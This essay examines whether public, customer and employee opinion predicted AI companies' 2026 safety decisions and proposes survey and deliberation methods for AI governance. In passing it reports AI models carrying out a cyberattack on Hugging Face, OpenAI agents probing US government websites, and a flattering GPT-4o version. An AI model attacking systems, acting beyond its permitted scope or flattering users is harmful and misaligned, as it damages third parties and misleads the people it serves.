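On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing the company and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. His announcement passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024.

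Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his position the same day. Several similar steps came before the surge of attention, so the surge may not have prompted these statements.

| Date (2026) | Event | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts model development | Its models' cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face |
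| Late July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop ways to pace AI | AI research may soon be automated |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Companies are acting irresponsibly |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Faster progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Its agents' unexpected actions on government websites |
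| Late November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI capability | Keeping people in control |
| 4 December | Anthropic responds to the proposed measure | The measure misses important capabilities and is easy to game |

Altman had already told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and the first reason he gives is how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, identifies the Hugging Face attack as the incident that motivated Amodei's essay.

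Amodei responded to Coxon directly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The quote connects Amodei's position to Coxon's argument, but doesn't show that Amodei acted because so many people had read it.

Company leaders have reasons not to admit giving in to pressure, so their stated motives don't establish whether they did. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Data centres were unpopular, the midterms were 51 days away, and legislators were demanding action. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown might have protected that lead.

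Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, OpenAI was trying to avoid pressure from shareholders rather than responding to it.

The number of views was also a poor measure of how much the public cared. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and had no obvious interest in making AI look unimportant. Navigator Research found that the salience of AI rose that month, but from a low level.

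The link to the November proposals is even weaker. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to preserve human control.

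On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure would be easy to game. This disagreement was technical, and its only connection to Coxon's resignation is that it came afterward. The proposals came within about four weeks of an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress, so fear of legislation could explain their timing at least as well as the events of September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also from November, sets out principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

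### Staff as an earlier signal

Employees can see unreleased models and internal test results, so their views might predict a company's safety decisions earlier than public opinion does. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out about six weeks before Amodei's essay. Its signatories included Pachocki and Kaplan, who were later central to the exchange in November and December.

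Staff opinion appears to have predicted what the companies did, but the statement was not independent of management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It may have been an early announcement of where the companies were heading rather than pressure on them to change, though a forecaster could use it in either case. The statement does not show what most employees thought, because people who didn't sign could have been opposed, indifferent or afraid for their jobs.

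A recent report on staff opinion has a similar limitation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their company's most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. These accounts are good evidence of a serious dispute, but the sources are not a random sample, so readers cannot calculate what share of either company's staff held each view.

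Mills's report appeared on 24 November, the day after Stanciuc's story on Pachocki's proposal and six days before Altman and Brockman's, so it gave little advance warning. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back and that it had delayed training a recent one to improve security. The article can't have caused the steps the companies had already taken, but the employees' concerns may have.

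The report offers a way to test whether staff opinion predicts what AI companies do. If the fears it describes affect conduct, researchers should see the companies release their strongest internal models later than usual, restrict access to them more tightly, or keep them internal. Researchers would need to compare how long these models stay internal with each company's usual delay between training and release, because every new model spends some time inside the company.

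Earlier staff protests have a mixed record. OpenAI formed a safety committee about two weeks after Leike's resignation in 2024, but said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next major model. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Both companies were reportedly negotiating a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Despite the letter, OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Department of War, then revised the wording on domestic surveillance after public criticism. Staff objections may also have influenced the terms.

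A resignation is more convincing evidence of sincerity when the person loses money by leaving. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but his resignation still reflects only one person's view. A confidential survey that asked all safety staff the same questions every few months would be a better measure of staff views, particularly if an outside organisation ran it and published the results.

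### How companies measure opinion themselves

Companies publish some research on what people want from AI. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on 1,250 interviews its model Claude had conducted about AI at work. Claude interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals, recruited largely through online platforms. Researchers set the aims and reviewed the interview plan. Claude adapted its questions to each person's answers in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes, and AI tools helped group the transcripts by theme.

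In these interviews, 86% of the general workforce group said AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its future effects. Claude could ask follow-up questions that a fixed survey can't. However, people who strongly dislike AI may have been less willing to talk to it, and Anthropic was using its own model to help interpret opinions about technology it sells. Anthropic later interviewed about 81,000 Claude users in the same way. The larger sample reduced random error, but the results were less representative of the public because everyone in it already used Claude. Neither project has a clear public link to a particular product or safety decision.

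An earlier Anthropic project did affect a product. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model and later added one of the principles, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for training Claude 3.

OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input in 2023. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible chatbot answers to contentious questions. It then used a model to compare their preferences with the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI revised some passages where people disagreed with the rules, and postponed or rejected other changes. Participants had no say in whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model or what safety tests that model should have to pass.

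Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the simplest measure of opinion, may have had the largest effect. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had added these ratings to the model's training, which had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery. People can approve of an answer when they read it and still object to a model that always agrees with them.

### Product changes and safety decisions

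There is modest evidence that customers' opinions can predict product changes. They are most useful when the complaint is specific, customers can leave, and the company can easily undo what it changed. Even then, the second GPT-4o protest shows that forecasters need usage data as well as posts, and companies rarely publish that data in time.

The evidence that public opinion predicts safety decisions is much weaker. Jones's daily measure of American support for AI had probably been falling for more than a year before the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, and the companies kept releasing stronger models during that time. OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents more closely than they followed changes in opinion. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September pause came hours after the company disclosed that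 it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on government websites. Two pauses at one company are too few to establish a rule, but a forecaster would have done better watching for serious incidents than for changes in sentiment.

Competition also weakens the effect of opinion on safety decisions. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o without giving a rival any advantage, whereas a company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its lead. *Pacing the Frontier* cites this pressure as a reason to involve governments, and Amodei argues that American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. A company could therefore keep going even if its customers, employees and investors all wanted a slowdown.

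## Using attitude measures in AI safety governance

Attitude measures have a weak record of forecasting safety decisions. A regulator or government AI safety institute could still use them to learn which harms people notice, find risks that specialists have overlooked, gauge how much risk people would accept, detect a loss of trust after an incident, and measure support for a rule.

A survey of a random sample is the best way to find out which harms people notice. Among UK adults in DSIT's new survey, 74% saw inaccurate information as a risk of AI, 69% named privacy and security, and 63% named job losses. 80% agreed that AI needs legislation to make it safer, which suggests ministers could start work on a safety law with broad public backing. This doesn't show how much support a particular bill would get, because people were responding to a general statement, and support for California's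 SB 1047 varied enormously depending on how the bill was described.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already uses attitude data. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and emotional support. It also followed a Reddit community for CharacterAI, a companion app. Negative posts spiked when the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Tests of a model's abilities would not have revealed these reactions. The posts can't show how common such dependence is, however, because users who coped well with an outage had little reason to write about it.

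The *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* describes a network through which the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) shared findings with other departments. There is little public evidence that any of these data have changed a specific safety decision.

Consent to risk is harder to measure because it depends on conditions. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. A single question about trust in agents would not have measured the effect of requiring approval.

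Users can't opt out of the dangers of a powerful new model the way they can refuse to approve a payment. A poll can show that most people would accept such a danger, but not that everyone consents to it. To check whether the majority's answer depends on the level of risk, pollsters could tell a random half of the sample that a project has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe and the other half that the chance is 1 in 10,000. If both halves give the same answers, the question measures general unease about AI rather than consent to a level of risk.

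### News as a source for risk assessment

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) argues that risk assessors concentrate on the technology and neglect what happens when people and institutions use it. Journalists can help fill that gap because they are independent of AI companies and can reach the people affected. They helped expose the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Two records of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incidents monitor, already draw on news reports.

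The researchers collected 31,252 English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a dated version of GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. The model had an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled harms. The table shows how often two of the categories appeared in articles that reported a harm.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use |
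|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

A company that assessed risks only from an American point of view might therefore give too little weight to concerns that are prominent elsewhere.

In the United States, 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. But the outlets often described different harms. Some right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on software that rejected mortgage applicants of colour. An official who saw only the percentages might think that both sides wanted the same remedy.

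*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same team, examined 27 countries. Of 16,312 articles that reported harms, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, 7.2% covered existential risks and 1.9% covered environmental risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%).

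These percentages are less reliable than those in the six-country study, because the classifier's F1 across all categories was only 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories with recall of at least 0.70, but some of these had precision in the low to mid 0.60s. A category with recall of 0.70 and precision of 0.63 would look about 11% more common than it was.

The study is more useful for finding neglected risks. Two of the researchers read 1,060 of the harms and compared them with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies. They found 16 kinds of risk missing from the list, including over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health. A safety body can add such risks to its own list without knowing exactly how often newspapers mention them.

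Both studies leave out articles in other languages and most of those behind paywalls, and neither covers Latin America. News editors also choose stories to interest readers, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to danger or public concern. Environmental harm came last in the 27-country study, yet two years later American voters were deciding dozens of local ballot measures on data centres. Few of the articles covered existential risk, but most Americans told Quinnipiac in 2026 that it concerned them.

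### A credible tracker

A safety body that wants to track attitudes over time would need to guard against the errors that undermined earlier measures. The table shows one possible design.

| Part | Specification | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey | The same five or six questions each quarter to 2,000 members of a probability panel | Unrepresentative samples and changes of wording |
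| Text stream | Posts and articles from fixed sources, labelled for stance by a stored model that nobody updates | Silent changes to the classifier |
| Hand-coded checks | A random 450 texts every month, with some of last year's mixed in | New slang, new users and drifting coders |
| Elite series | Confidential surveys of researchers, legislators and AI company safety staff, reported separately from speeches and filings | Strategic public statements |
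| Published data | Full questionnaire, anonymised answers, codebook, prompts and code | Selective reporting |
| Registered forecasts | Dated predictions of named decisions, alongside a simple baseline | Hindsight |

With 2,000 respondents and a loss of precision from weighting similar to the AP-NORC poll's, a change between two quarters would have to exceed about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant. The 450 hand labels should give the text-stream estimate a margin of error of about 3 points after correction for classification errors.

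The public and elite series should stay separate because an average of the two could hide important changes. If support for a rule rose by ten points among the public and fell by ten among legislators, the average would not change.

Fixed questions eventually go out of date, as a question about chatbots would if most people began using agents. Before replacing a question, pollsters should ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for at least one wave. That would show how much of any change in the results came from the wording.

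Parts of this design already exist. Britain's energy department has completed 15 waves of a survey on energy and climate change since autumn 2021 (DESNZ, 2026), so governments can sustain a frequent tracker. Jones spends less than $5 a day on respondents for his survey and publishes the data, but he forecasts only the survey's future results. To be useful for governance, forecasts would have to cover decisions, such as whether a legislature will pass a named bill or a company will delay a model. The tracker's staff could publish two probabilities for each decision, one using the attitude data and one ignoring them, and compare the accuracy of the two sets after a few years.

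### False alarms

Suppose a safety institute wants to know within a week whether an incident has damaged trust in AI. It sets an alarm to go off when the weekly measure of trust falls more than two standard deviations below its usual level. If nothing has changed and the readings follow a normal distribution, each has a 2.275% chance of setting off the alarm. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

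52 × 0.02275 ≈ 1.2.

That may be tolerable for one series. But an institute that followed five questions in each of four countries would have 20 series and about 24 false alarms a year. If trust really fell twice that year and the alarm caught both falls, 24 of the 26 alarms would be false.

Raising the threshold to 3.1 standard deviations would cut the total to about one false alarm a year across all 20 series. But it would also lower the chance of detecting a real three-standard-deviation drop in trust in its first week, from 84% to 46%.

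Requiring two consecutive weeks below the original threshold works better if the institute can wait. This rule would produce about one false alarm every two years across the 20 series. It would have a 71% chance of detecting a lasting drop of three standard deviations by the second week, the same as with the higher threshold.

These figures assume that each week's random error is independent of the last. In practice, a burst of posts about one event can continue for weeks and affect several series at once, so false alarms would tend to cluster.

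Small samples also limit what an alarm can detect. Jones's survey gets 77 answers a week, so its weekly average has a standard error of about 0.18. To cross a threshold of two standard errors, support would have to drop by 0.36 in a week, about two-thirds of the decline he measured over two years.

An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than trigger a policy. Staff could check the hand-coded texts, look for a change in the data source, and ask a larger random sample a few questions.

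### Fear, manipulation and privacy

Safety priorities shouldn't be set by poll, because people may worry about a harmless system and ignore a dangerous one they have never heard of. An institute worried about AI-designed pathogens, for example, shouldn't switch to working on chatbot errors just because more survey respondents mention them. But while specialists can estimate how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, the public can help judge which harms are acceptable and who should bear them. Unfounded fear can matter too, for instance if it stops patients from using a reliable diagnostic tool.

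People also have a reason to manipulate a measure once it influences decisions. Suppose a regulator reviews its rules whenever more than 45% of posts about AI are hostile. In a month with 10,000 posts, of which 40% are hostile, a campaigner could push the share above 45% by adding 1,000 machine-written attacks. An AI company could keep it down by flooding the platform with praise. A probability panel is much harder to flood, and agreeing on questions with an opponent, as AIPI did for SB 1047, makes slanted wording less likely. Neither safeguard stops an advertising campaign from changing people's opinions just before a survey.

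Governments that measure trust in AI may be tempted to raise the score for its own sake. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, the Tony Blair Institute used a survey of 3,727 adults to examine how the British government can "improve public attitudes towards AI" and speed up its adoption. The think tank wants to build "justified trust", which AI would have to earn. But if ministers judged an agency by its trust score, the agency might choose publicity over making AI safer because publicity costs less. An independent statistical office would be better placed to track attitudes than a department responsible for promoting AI.

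Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring posts than to running surveys. In a privacy notice for a government survey, Ipsos UK (2026) tells participants that taking part is voluntary, that they can withdraw consent, and that the department won't be able to identify them. People whose posts an agency collects have no such choice. A stance label can be a record of someone's political views, and critics of a government's AI policy might post less if they knew officials were classifying them.

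Supporters of monitoring can reply that the posts are public and the agency needs only totals. The agency could replace usernames with random codes, which would still let analysts avoid counting prolific users many times. It could also withhold exact quotations, which a search engine can trace, and figures for very small groups. These steps make misuse less likely, but the users still haven't consented. A safety body should therefore rely mainly on surveys and collect posts only for questions that surveys answer badly, such as what went wrong during a sudden outage.

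### Asking informed citizens

Even a perfect tracking survey would record many opinions that people formed with little information. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject and put questions to experts, and survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations.

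*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys before and after the discussions but did not take part in them.

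The share of forum participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. These before-and-after figures don't account for any change in the control group. The discussions may not have caused all of the increase, because many participants also tried chatbots for the first time. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

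The results on specific proposals are more informative because Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' support with changes in the control group. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points more than in the control group in Brazil and by 0.60 points more in the United States. When the proposal said that users would be told and could delete their chat history, support rose by 0.57 points more than in the control group in Brazil and by 0.51 points more in the United States. Designers and regulators could use the distinction participants drew between these two proposals.

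Many opinions barely changed, however. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. In the United States, only four of 36 were significant, compared with an expected two or so.

Chang and colleagues are too confident in saying that their results apply to each country's general population. They recruited from opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the people who answered the first survey completed the process. Weighting for age, gender and education can't correct for participants' greater willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI.

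EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports how self-selection affected recruitment for a Swiss assembly. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 survey responses, and 177 of those respondents volunteered for the assembly. University graduates made up 44.0% of respondents and 49.2% of volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11.2% of respondents and 6.8% of volunteers. The organisers then chose 40 members by weighted draw, which lowered the share of graduates to 37.5% and raised the share on the right to 8.1%.

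In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly met for four days in November 2025 and turned its members' concerns into 20 proposals that a government could consider, including one for a federal AI office. Members also asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

Deliberation has its own biases. *Beyond Polarization* found that the support people expressed during discussions strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted, especially when they justified their views well. Good reasons seem to matter, but the wish to agree with others may matter too. The choice of experts and briefing materials can also influence the result, so organisers should publish both and let critics of each side review them.

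Small groups also give imprecise estimates. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, shortly after legislators postponed it. The Colorado control group had 67 members. If researchers compared only the two Colorado groups' final answers, a difference of up to 18 percentage points could be due to chance.

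A safety body could use a tracking survey to decide when a citizens' assembly is worth paying for. If concern about AI agents rose for several quarters, it could convene an assembly on what agents should be allowed to do. In the next survey, it could ask all respondents whether they support the assembly's recommendations, but tell only a random half that other citizens wrote them. Comparing the two halves would show whether knowing this increases support among people who did not take part.

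Some governments have started to use citizens' assemblies on AI policy. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how Snohomish County, Washington, brought together 29 randomly selected residents in spring 2026. They spent about 40 hours drawing up recommendations for the county's own use of AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent British assembly, which could return to the same questions as the technology changes.
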